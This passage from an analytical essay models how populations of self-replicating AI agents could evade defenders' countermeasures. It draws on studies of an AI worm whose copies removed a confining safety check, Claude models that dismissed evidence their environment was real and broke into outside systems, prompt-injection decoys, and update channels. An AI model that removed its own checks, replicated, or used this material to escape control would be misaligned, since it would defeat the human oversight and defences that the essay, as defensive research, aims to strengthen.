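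Copies with identical weights and the same harness already behave somewhat differently. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and each copy works from its own context, meaning the instructions, files and earlier results in front of it. In Palisade's tests, the same weights succeeded in some runs and failed in others. When a model succeeds only sometimes, another copy may get through after the first has failed, so the Toronto worm's retries by different copies have some value.

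Random variation in the words each copy chooses won't protect copies from an input that reliably makes the model malfunction. Giving copies different instructions might help a little, since it can keep some of them from encountering the input. For instance, copies told not to read web pages would escape a countermeasure planted on one, but they also couldn't learn anything else from the web.

### Changing the weights

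One countermeasure that targets an agent's weights is a list of fingerprints, short codes calculated from files, that lets a hosting company spot a known set of weights on its machines. Changing a single number in the weights changes an exact fingerprint but makes no noticeable difference to the model.

The other kind is an input that exploits how the model works. Avoiding that takes a larger change, usually fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that inputs that got a public base model to ignore its safety training also worked on fine-tuned versions of it, and worked better than inputs developed on unrelated models.

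This is bad for a company that builds a product on a public model, but defenders facing a population of rogue copies could use it. They could download the base model, develop a countermeasure on it and have a fair chance that it would work on fine-tuned variants they had never captured. It wouldn't work on all of them, because transfer to fine-tuned variants is better than to unrelated models but still incomplete. But the variants clearly share more weaknesses than one would expect from how many of them there are.

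Fine-tuning also leaves the surrounding software unchanged, so a bug in the harness affects the fine-tuned copies just as it affected the original, unless someone changes the harness too.

### Switching to another base model

The most thorough way to vary the copies is to run them on models from different developers. An input tuned to one model's peculiarities is less likely to work on an unrelated model. If the copies reach their models over the internet, this also means no single company can cut them all off, as Google could with PROMPTFLUX.

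In practice, giving copies different models means choosing from those that already exist. Tan and colleagues note that developers start from public models because training one from scratch is prohibitively expensive. The choice is therefore limited to published models that are good enough for the task, and some of those are fine-tuned versions of others.

Even a complete change of model leaves the copies exposed to anything that acts on their surroundings. If they all enter through the same Windows flaw, one patch keeps them all out. They may also share a messaging protocol, and Stamp's point about shared protocols applies to it.

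### Why different variants can still fall together

Suppose a population consists of five variants and a typical countermeasure defeats half of all possible variants. If the variants fail independently, the chance that a countermeasure defeats all five is one half multiplied by itself five times, or about 3 percent. This calculation is wrong if their failures are correlated.

Engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own programs for the same task and the computer takes a majority vote on the answer. The scheme works best if the teams make different mistakes. In the 1980s Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why nobody should assume they do. Some inputs are harder than others, and a hard input is likely to make several programs fail at once.

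Their model also applies to countermeasures. Let θ be the probability that a given countermeasure defeats a randomly chosen variant. A crude countermeasure might have a θ of 0.1, and one that attacks something nearly all variants share might have a θ of 0.95. The probability that a countermeasure defeats all of n randomly chosen variants is θⁿ. Averaged across all countermeasures, this probability is E[θⁿ]. Averaging θ first and then raising the result to the power n gives (E[θ])ⁿ, which is too low for two or more variants whenever θ differs between countermeasures.

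With two variants the error has a simple form:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how widely its values are spread. The more countermeasures differ in how broadly they work, the more often one of them works on both variants. In the table below, the average θ is 0.5 in every row, and only the spread changes.

| How θ varies between countermeasures | Both of 2 variants fall | All 5 fall | All 20 fall |
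|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 25% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| Half defeat every variant, half defeat none | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the bottom row, adding variants achieves nothing because, however different they look, they are the same in every respect that affects whether a countermeasure works.

The table also describes countermeasures chosen at random, whereas defenders choose theirs by testing. They need two attempts on average to find one that defeats everything in the bottom row, but 32 to find one that defeats all five variants in the top row, where nothing they learn from the failures helps them.

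But the 3 percent figure makes variety look better than it is, because defenders can use several countermeasures together. Suppose each countermeasure has an independent 50 percent chance of defeating any given variant. Five of them together have a 97 percent chance of defeating any one variant. To have about the same chance (96 percent) of defeating all five variants, defenders need seven. So even perfectly independent variants would raise the requirement only from five countermeasures to seven, provided that defenders can deliver all of them to every copy. That is a big condition, since each extra countermeasure costs money and may disrupt uninvolved machines.

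### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of independence in 1986, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming threat. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that they failed together significantly more often than independent programs would have. A follow-up study traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

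The students all worked from the same specification and found the same parts of the problem difficult, although they had not copied from one another.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages to produce up to 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different coding tools did not guarantee different failures. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different tools and both had some failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

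Most of the failures came from one mistake. The program sometimes has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this error in Pascal, Python and Rust.

Variety still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs into every possible trio and took a majority vote. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst trio failed 419 times, because at least two of its members failed on the same input each time.

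A population of replicators needs only one variant, not a majority, to survive and reproduce. By that standard the AI-written programs did very well, since 27 of the 48 never failed and so no input defeated all of them. Copies might do worse against countermeasures, because the researchers drew their inputs at random, while defenders would search for inputs that break the remaining 27.

### How alike language models are

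Those programs were ordinary software once the models had written them, but a larger study shows more directly which changes make models fail differently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three styles of instruction: a plain request, encouragement to reason step by step, and a call for an unconventional solution.

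After setting aside programs that failed the most basic tests, the researchers counted how often two programs for the same problem failed on the same inputs. In about two-thirds of pairs, the overlap was significantly greater than chance. Overlap was greatest between programs from the same model. Changing the language made a moderate difference, and changing the instructions made almost none, even when the model was told to be unconventional.

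That is discouraging for anyone hoping to diversify copies just by changing their instructions. A measure of how similarly the programs were written shows the same pattern. In C++, two programs from the same model scored 0.76 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.55 for two programs from different models, while the style of instruction changed the score by only 0.02 or 0.03.

Switching models helped, but only partly. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five programs from different models gave 44 percent of the improvement that independence would have given, compared with 24 percent when all five came from the same model.

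Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted value. On a scale where zero means independence, the average overlap rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. A countermeasure designed to make a model malfunction would probably resemble an edge case more than an ordinary input, so the figures for ordinary inputs may overstate how much variety helps. However, the choice of model also mattered more on edge cases.

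Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler kind of failure in more than 350 models: wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

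Random guessing is a rather low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two strangers would probably also agree more than a third of the time. But a defender can exploit a weakness that two models share without knowing why they share it.

Models agreed more when they shared a developer or a basic architecture. But a different developer doesn't guarantee a different model. When both were wrong, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

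They also found that more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion using a measure that also accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. If the trend continues, a population will gain less from mixing base models as the models improve.

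In the programming study, by contrast, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, though several programs from one strong model still failed alike. The two findings could both be true, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong answers matched, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether programs failed the same tests. Most of the twelve models in the programming study were also small or old by late-2026 standards. It is still uncertain whether better models are more alike in the weaknesses that defenders could use.

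None of these experiments measured θ for a real countermeasure. A model that answers a chemistry question wrongly keeps running, and its error doesn't harm a population of agents. The results do show that θ varies widely across the tasks on which researchers have measured shared failures, and that the easiest changes reduce the overlap least. Both findings probably hold for countermeasures too.

### What variety costs

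Some variants don't work. In the repeat of the Knight–Leveson experiment, 21 of the 69 attempts failed before the main test. Twelve produced no usable program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers. Someone has to test each variant before relying on it, or accept that some copies will be useless.

The risk accumulates when a program keeps rewriting itself. If each hourly rewrite had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of breaking the program and nothing checked the result, 38 percent of copies would be broken after a day. A self-rewriting program therefore needs a good test of whether the new version works, but that test is another part that every copy shares.

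Mixing base models lowers the success rate more, because the alternatives to the best model are by definition worse. In a rough estimate from the Palisade results, the best of the four Qwen models has an R of about 1.3 at four attempts per copy. If each copy instead installs one of the four at random, the average success rate drops by half to 16 percent, R falls to about 0.65 and the population dies out. A mixture of just the two best models gives an R of about 1.05, which is barely enough to sustain the population.

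If each variant copies only its own weights, the others don't hold back the best model, but its descendants multiply while the rest dwindle, and the population ends up nearly uniform again. In Lively's simulation, parasites kept the fastest-growing clone from taking over. Among AI agents, nothing would stop the leading model from doing so, at least until defenders had a countermeasure against it. A lasting mixture of models would therefore need someone to maintain it and accept slower growth.

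These estimates rest on a few dozen runs per model against easy targets. A population with several equally good models to choose from would lose much less, and that may soon be realistic as more developers publish capable models. But preparing the variants also takes computing power. Fine-tuning takes far less than training from scratch, but it still needs graphics processors that could otherwise be running copies, and each additional base model is another large file to store and move.

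Diversity also makes coordination harder. Copies on different models may read the same instruction differently, whereas identical copies should read it in roughly the same way. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer about teams of AI agents in ordinary business use, warns that real diversity takes deliberate design and may require giving up some consistency or efficiency. Variants that cooperate closely also need common message formats and ways of recognising each other, which defenders can use against all of them.

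### Whether an agent would change its own weights

A further reason to expect uniform weights applies if the agents themselves decide how to copy. It rests on an argument about what an agent with goals would have reason to do, not on experiments.

An agent's goals depend at least partly on its weights. Further training can change a model in ways that nobody fully predicts, so a retrained copy might pursue different goals. It might not help the original agent achieve its own goals, and might compete with it for the same machines. An agent that cares about its goals should therefore prefer exact copies. A copy on another base model would be riskier still, since it would share none of the original's weights.

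The argument assumes that the agent has stable goals stored in its weights. If the goal is instead written in the instructions, a different model can adopt it by reading them. In Palisade's tests, the Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model, and no attachment to their own weights prevented this. But they were following a prompt and could not copy their own weights, so the tests are weak evidence of what they would choose for themselves.

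Even an agent with firm goals might risk making altered copies if it expected a single countermeasure to destroy every exact copy, since a few survivors that mostly shared its goals would be better than none. It could test the altered copies first, although developers themselves have trouble establishing what a model will do outside a test. The argument doesn't apply to a criminal who runs a population of agents, because the criminal has no reason to preserve a model's goals and would alter the weights whenever that was useful.

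If the argument is right, populations that agents control will vary mostly in code and harness, which are easy to change with little risk to the agents' goals. The copies would still share the same weights, much as the corn lines of 1970 shared one cytoplasm.

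## Copies that reason about the measures used against them

Shared weights may be less of a weakness for AI copies than shared cytoplasm was for corn, because a copy of a capable model can notice that something is stopping it, work out what it is, and try something else without any change to its weights.

Biologists have a theory of how populations escape something that is killing them. It is a useful baseline because the escape it describes involves no reasoning.

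### Escape by mutation

When organisms die faster than they reproduce, the population shrinks towards extinction unless a resistant type appears and multiplies in time. Biologists call this escape evolutionary rescue. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) describes it as either helpful or harmful to people. Conservationists hope for it in threatened species, while doctors try to prevent it in bacteria.

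Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, worked through a simple case. A population of N₀ individuals shrinks by a fraction r each generation, and each newborn has a small chance u of being a resistant mutant. About N₀/r individuals live during the whole decline, so the expected number of new mutants is

M = N₀u/r

Most of these mutants leave no lasting descendants. Even a well-adapted one can die by bad luck while its type is still rare. If resistance adds an advantage s, each mutant's chance of establishing itself, π, is about 2(s − r) as long as that number is small. The expected number of successful mutants is then Mπ, and the population survives if there is at least one. The probability of that is

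1 − exp(−Mπ)

In one simulation, a population of 10,000 shrank by a third of a percent per generation, with a mutation rate of one in a million and a 1 percent advantage for resistant mutants. Such a population produces about three resistant mutants on average (M), but each has only about a 1.3 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage (π). The population therefore usually dies out, with only about a 4 percent chance of rescue.

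Resistant individuals may also be present from the start. Orr and Unckless found that they are more likely than new mutants to save the population if their initial share exceeds u/r, the mutation rate divided by the population's rate of decline. Skeleton weed survived in Australia in roughly this way.

Treatment can reduce either M or π. In *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024) modelled bacteria under antibiotics with the same kind of formula. When the drugs had equal effects on growth, those that stopped bacteria from multiplying lowered M, because fewer births mean fewer mutants. Those that killed bacteria were better at lowering π. Two drugs together were almost always better than one at the same total dose, mainly because a mutant resistant to one drug was still affected by the other.

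Exact copying reduces M almost to zero. A computer can check a copied file against the original and repeat the transfer if they differ. An undetected error would change one number among billions, which is very unlikely to produce resistance. If M is zero, as with the original WannaCry file, which could not change by itself, the formula gives no chance of survival. By this measure, software that cannot reason is worse off than a biological clone, which mutates occasionally.

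### Escape by reasoning

Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and a useful one helps the population only when its carriers outbreed the rest. An AI agent can work on the specific obstacle it faces by reading an error message, guessing the cause and testing the guess. The population can benefit without the other copies having to die.

Suppose the copies together make n attempts to get around a countermeasure, and each attempt has probability a of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. For small a, this is very close to 1 − exp(−na), which is the rescue formula with na in place of Mπ.

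Attempts by identical copies are not really independent, however. There may be some way of thinking about the problem that none of them will ever try. Let b be the chance that all the copies share such a blind spot, so that no number of attempts will help. The chance of escape is then

(1 − b)(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ)

The table shows the result when a is 0.001, or one success in a thousand attempts.

| Attempts (n) | No shared blind spot (b = 0) | b = 0.3 | b = 0.9 |
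|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 44% | 6% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 70% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 70% | 10% |

With b at 0.3, the chance of escape levels off at 70 percent after 10,000 attempts. More copies of the same model can't raise it further because they share the same blind spot. Copies of a different model might, but only partly, since different models share many of their errors.

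These values are illustrative, because nobody has measured a or b for a real countermeasure. The formula also oversimplifies. In practice, a would vary between countermeasures, and b would stand for all the cases in which a was effectively zero.

Identical copies may make fewer distinct attempts to get around a countermeasure than their number suggests, because copies with the same evidence will often try the same thing. A copy also has to be running and notice that something is wrong before it can respond. A countermeasure that stops every copy within minutes leaves very little time to reason about it, and one that is hard to notice, like EmoCrash, may prompt no attempts at all.

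### The Toronto worm

The best evidence on what repeated attempts can achieve comes from a worm built in Toronto. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small, freely downloadable model could drive a worm that devises its own attacks. Unlike WannaCry, which carried one way of breaking in, the Toronto worm examined each machine, identified likely weaknesses, wrote an attack for them and tried a different approach if the attack failed.

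The model dates from 2025 and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers focused on the harness and did not train the model further. The harness split each attack into stages, recorded what had failed and made the model abandon unproductive ideas, which it otherwise tended to keep pursuing.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. These included Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. The averages per run were as follows.

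| Stage | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 |
| Hosts on which the worm gained administrator control | 23.1 |
| Hosts on which it started a new copy | 20.4 |

The paper gives the middle figure as 73.8 percent of the network, but that is 23.1 out of 31.3. As a share of all 33 hosts, it is 70 percent. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most.

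Attempts to take over a host succeeded 44 percent of the time on average, with every host weighted equally. The rate across all attempts was lower, about a third (337 of 996), because the copies kept returning to the hosts that resisted them. This persistence meant that the worm as a whole did much better than any one attempt. When it identified the right weakness and still failed, the cause was usually faulty attack code rather than a bad idea.

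Retrying helped much more on some hosts than on others. The copies broke into one web server in all 15 attempts, but into two other hosts only once each, in 49 and 54 attempts. The copies all used the same model and tended to get stuck in the same places. We can't tell whether those two hosts would be hard for any attacker or only for this model, since the researchers tested no other. But the copies broke into every host at least once, so the study found no complete blind spot. This may be because the researchers had planted only known kinds of weakness.

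The worm made about 66 attempts per week-long run, so a population the same size would need nearly three years to make the 10,000 attempts in the earlier example. A much larger population, or one with a faster model, could make them in days. Getting round a countermeasure might also take less work than breaking into a machine.

Three of the hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control of these hosts in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent), using public information about the flaws that the harness supplied. For two of the three hosts, a single document with published instructions was enough. The result shows that a model can act on information missing from its weights, so a gap in its training need not limit it permanently.

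The test conditions favoured the worm. Every host had at least one weakness it could exploit, every host could reach every other, and no antivirus program, intrusion detection or active firewall was running. During the 15 runs, new copies sent their queries to a shared pool of graphics processors instead of running the model themselves. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a compromised machine in 22 of 32 attempts, but it started with the administrator's password. The worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, and the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. Nobody was trying to stop it, so the success rates are poor estimates of how well it would do against a real countermeasure.

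The closest thing to a countermeasure in the study was a faulty safety check. Guan and colleagues had built it into the worm to make a copy quit unless it was running inside a virtual machine like those in the laboratory. On two operating systems, the check malfunctioned, and new copies quit as soon as they started. Several times, without being instructed to, the parent copy read the error message, found the check in the program, removed it and launched the new copy successfully.

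People had to edit WannaCry before it could get past a very similar check, whereas the Toronto worm did so without outside help. But the Toronto worm had a clear error message to work from and could edit the program that contained the check. The controls that actually confined it ran on the machines hosting the virtual network, where it could not reach them, and they held in every run. Copies would probably find it much harder to reason their way past a countermeasure if they could neither see why they were failing nor change what was stopping them.

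Another accident showed that a population can recover from a single copy. In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, they had mistakenly packed administrator passwords for the test network into the worm's files. The worm found the passwords and spread very fast. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which spread through the network again.

### Planted text and decoys

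An AI agent reads whatever it finds and plans its next step accordingly, so defenders can influence it by choosing what it finds.

One method is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and follow it as if its user had written it. Criminals use this against other people's AI systems. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, used it against AI attackers. They set up decoy services with obvious flaws. When an agent exploited one, the decoy's reply contained hidden instructions that either kept the agent busy with pointless tasks or led it to give the defenders access to its own machine. The method worked more than 95 percent of the time against models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions.

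False information may last longer as a defence. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted items such as fake passwords, misleading software versions and notes claiming that a machine had no flaws. On average, an item worked as intended 55 to 68 percent of the time, depending on the model. The same items were generally less effective when phrased as instructions, because the models or the services running them often detected the manipulation.

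The researchers then planted ten items on each of 11 practice machines and let an agent based on GPT-4o attack every machine three times. The agent failed in all 33 runs. This result slightly overstates the defence's effect, because the agent had found no way into three of the machines even without the planted items, though it had broken into seven of the other eight.

An attacker that knows about such traps might avoid them. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a warning that described the defence. The traps then worked only 1 percent of the time, but the agent also rejected 94 percent of the harmless information, which made it useless as an attacker. The most balanced version of the agent took a vote among several ways of detecting traps, and it fell for 14 percent of the traps and rejected 25 percent of the harmless information. At 14 percent per trap, an agent that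 meets ten traps has a 78 percent chance of falling for at least one.

Using ten traps favours the defenders, who need only one to work. A population of copies could shift the advantage back to the attackers. If each copy has a 22 percent chance of passing all ten traps and the copies fail independently, a group of 20 will almost certainly include one that gets through. But if the copies are identical and all fall for the same trap, none will get through. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested one attacker at a time, so their results don't show which case is more realistic.

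Newer tests differ widely on how well deception works. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which fake entry points next to the real flaw reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent. Planted text worked far better in a test by the security company Tracebit, where takeovers of administrator accounts fell from 57 to 5 percent. The Tracebit result deserves less weight because it comes from a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026).

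Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers in *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper for the security company Horizon3.ai. They concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people.

The position of the decoys may explain some of the variation. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, first placed decoys beside a real weakness, a page that leaked a working key to some protected records. In both sessions with decoys, an agent built on a small model ignored them and used the leaked key. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a fake one and tested another small model with three arrangements.

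| What the page contained | Sessions in which the agent stole the records | Sessions in which the system detected the agent and cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing (the leak was closed) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak. The fake key added detection, which is still useful against replicators because defenders can use it to locate a copy. But in a later trial, a legitimate AI agent that already had a valid key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. A trap that catches every copy of a model may also catch copies doing legitimate work.

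Agents can also get better at spotting decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent correctly identified 97 percent of a set of decoy systems when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19 percent when they did not. This looks more promising for attackers than the warning that paralysed GPT-4o. However, recognising well-known decoy software is easier than working out which files on a real machine are false.

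### One misjudgement in every copy

Copies can also make the same mistake without anyone trying to trick them. In its September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

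These models were not a population of replicators, and four failures are not enough to show how many other runs noticed the mistake. But the same kind of misjudgement occurred in separate incidents. If a model tends to explain away a certain kind of evidence, adding copies is a poor way to correct the error, because each copy has the same tendency. A vote among them could even make the wrong conclusion look well supported.

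WannaCry also misidentified real computers as test systems, but it shut down, whereas the Claude models continued. Convincing a population of replicators that they are in a test could therefore stop them or make them more reckless. Defenders would need to know how the particular model behaves when it believes it is being tested.

### Rehearsing on an exact copy

If defenders have the model that the replicators run on, as they can when anyone can download its weights, they can run it in a sealed network, apply a planned countermeasure and watch what the copies try. They can repeat this thousands of times from the same starting point. They couldn't do this with a human intruder, who would remember earlier attempts and could take part in only one at a time.

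Defenders have to know which model they are facing before they can rehearse. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues designed decoy services to identify it. An agent can get the passwords or keys it is after only by doing something revealing, such as naming its model or writing a short description of a change it wants to make. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The researchers used the declared names and the writing together to pick the right model out of 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, they picked the right harness out of four in 92 percent of runs, using signs such as how long the harness waits for a slow reply.

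When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing still helped identify them. The method can only recognise models already on its list, and a fine-tuned variant might not match any of them. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that identification would let defenders test their measures against the software they face, but they did not try this.

Rehearsal is good at exposing countermeasures that won't last. If one attempt in a hundred gets round a countermeasure, 300 rehearsals have a 95 percent chance of revealing the problem. Rare escapes are much harder to rule out. If defenders run 10,000 rehearsals and see no escapes, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95 percent confident that a, the chance that any one attempt escapes, is below 3 in 10,000. But if a is close to that limit, a population that makes 10,000 attempts has a 95 percent chance of escaping.

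Defenders would need about 60 rehearsals for every attempt the population will make, or roughly 600,000 in this example, to be equally confident that the risk of escape is below 5 percent. Rehearsing on that scale would take a lot of computation, since the Toronto worm needed hundreds of queries to its model for each target. Defenders need fewer rehearsals if they act quickly, which keeps n small, or if they combine several countermeasures that fail for different reasons, as doctors do with antibiotics.

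Rehearsals also depend on realistic conditions. Even if the weights are identical, a copy that has been running for weeks works from its own instructions, records and past failures, which may lead it to an idea that a fresh copy would not have. Capturing a working copy with its memory intact would help, but it would give defenders only one of many histories.

Attackers can rehearse too, because the tools from *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* and *Cloak, Honey, Trap* are open source. Anyone preparing a population of replicators can test it against these tools and adjust the harness before release. Defenders have the advantage with countermeasures they keep secret, because they can study weights already in circulation while the copies can't practise against ones they haven't encountered. The advantage lasts until a copy finds a way round the countermeasure, or someone outside finds one and sends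 it to the copies.

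## Copies that fetch updates

If a copy finds a way around a countermeasure, the fix protects only that copy and its offspring unless the others can get it through an update channel. A copy or a human operator publishes the fix in a place the copies check. Each copy that checks installs it and keeps running on the same machine with its memory intact.

The sooner a fix arrives, the more copies are left to fetch it. If a countermeasure removes half of the remaining copies every day, 92 percent are left after three hours, but only about one in a thousand after ten days. Copies that a countermeasure stops at once, as the kill switch stopped WannaCry, can't fetch anything.

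### Whether organisms receive updates

A beneficial mutation normally spreads only as its carriers multiply, so an individual born without it never gets it. Bacteria are an exception because they often acquire new genes during their lifetimes.

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small pieces of DNA separate from the main chromosome. One cell can pass a copy of a plasmid to a neighbour by direct contact, often within minutes. The neighbour keeps its own chromosome, gains the plasmid's genes and can pass them on. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer. In the late 1950s, Japanese researchers studying dysentery found that resistance to several antibiotics could pass in one step from one species of gut bacterium to another.

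Animals and plants benefit much less than bacteria from picking up new genes during their lives. A vaccine prepares an animal's immune system for a particular germ, and a corn plant can strengthen its defences after an attack, but neither the animal nor the plant gains a new gene. So the contrast with AI copies holds for crops, but for bacteria it is a matter of degree. A bacterium can receive a plasmid from a cell it touches whether or not the plasmid is useful, whereas an AI copy can look for a fix to its specific problem.

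### Generations and downloads

If a countermeasure kills every individual except one that has a fix, and the survivor's descendants double in number at a steady rate, the population reaches a million after 20 doublings.

| How the fix spreads | Time per doubling | Time to reach a million |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of an annual crop | 1 year | 20 years |
| Reproduction of bacteria in good conditions | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
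| Reproduction of AI copies at the Toronto worm's pace | 1.6 days | about a month |
| A small file that a million running copies look for every three hours | does not apply | 3 hours at most |

Guan and colleagues measured growth from one copy to about 21 in a week, and the figure for AI copies comes from that growth. Their network had only 33 hosts, so the worm was running out of targets and might have grown faster in a larger network. The three-hour interval comes from Conficker, a 2008 worm.

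Bacteria can spread a trait by reproducing almost as fast as AI copies can download an update, so reproduction is slow only in organisms with long generations. The larger difference is that a download preserves the copies that already exist. If a million AI copies had to be replaced by the descendants of one survivor, each descendant would have to break into a machine.

The gap widens when a fix is only slightly useful. If carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave, the time for them to grow from a share p of the population to a share q is

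ln[(q/(1 − q)) ÷ (p/(1 − p))] / ln(1 + s)

generations. A mutation with a 10 percent advantage (s = 0.1) needs about 193 generations to go from one in a million to 99 percent. A download takes the same three hours whether the improvement is large or tiny.

### What an update can change

Updates to knowledge, instructions, code and weights differ greatly in size, and each fixes a different kind of weakness. The times below assume each copy can receive 100 megabits per second and a single server can send 10 gigabits per second. The first three sizes are rough guesses, and the size for weights is for a 27-billion-parameter model.

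| What changes | Size | Time for one copy | Time for one server to supply a million copies | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 10 kilobytes | under a second | 8 seconds | a missing fact, such as a newly published flaw or the signs of a decoy |
| Instructions | 10 kilobytes | under a second | 8 seconds | a risky habit, such as reading pages that may contain planted text |
| Code | 10 megabytes | about a second | 2 hours | a bug in the harness, such as the one behind EmoCrash |
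| Weights | 54 gigabytes | 72 minutes | 500 days | an input that makes the model malfunction, or a lack of skill |

Knowledge is the only one of these that the Toronto worm's copies routinely shared. They used new security advisories and sent every password they found to a common store, so a copy on one machine could log in with a password that another had found moments earlier. They also reserved targets so that no two would attack the same host. This sharing explains why the worm spread so fast in the run with the leaked administrator passwords, and how the one surviving copy could rebuild the population. Guan and colleagues did not instruct the worm to improve its code or weights, although it sometimes edited its code to get past an obstacle.

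Sending new weights to every copy from one place is slow, but there are faster ways to update copies. Fine-tuning can produce an adapter, a file of changes to a model's weights that is often less than 1 percent of the model's size. Copies can also pass the full weights to one another. If each copy that has the weights sends them to one other copy every 72 minutes, the number of copies that have them doubles each time and reaches a million in a day. In the Toronto worm's design, copies on machines without a suitable graphics processor don't need the weights, because they send their queries to a copy that has such a processor. Replacing the model on that copy's machine would immediately change every copy that queries it.

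An update can't fix a problem that stops a copy from fetching updates. For example, EmoCrash crashed Emotet before it could contact its operators, so the affected machines couldn't receive the fix.

### The Emotet and Qakbot takedowns

Emotet's operators managed their infected machines through several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, police from eight countries took control of this network from the inside and redirected the infected machines to police-controlled servers, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

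The police then used Emotet's update routine against it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that they replaced the malware on the servers with a file they had written, which infected machines would download at their next scheduled update. The file cut each machine off from Emotet's operators but did not remove other malware Emotet had already installed. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that roughly one million computers received an update meant to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. The better-known figure of 1.6 million is the number of computers that investigators identified as apparently infected at some point in the nine and a half months before the operation.

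Five months before the takedown, the operators had used the same channel to distribute the version that defeated EmoCrash. Eurojust and Europol describe Emotet as polymorphic, meaning that its code changed from one download to the next. This variety did not help the operators in January, because all the copies fetched their updates from the same servers.

The FBI did something similar in August 2023 to Qakbot, malware that several ransomware groups used to get into victims' networks. Investigators gained access to the online panel from which criminals controlled the infected machines. They then redirected the machines' traffic through FBI servers, which instructed the machines to download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Krebs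 on Security (2023) reports that the 700,000 were infections over the previous year, and that the operation removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of machines.

Both operations show how vulnerable a central channel can make a botnet, but neither happened quickly. Emotet had been active since 2014 and Qakbot since 2007, and the police needed court orders and cooperation between many countries. Cleaning the machines did not remove the people who ran the botnets, which is presumably why Emotet was back within the year. A population of AI agents with no human operator might have nobody to rebuild it after a takedown.

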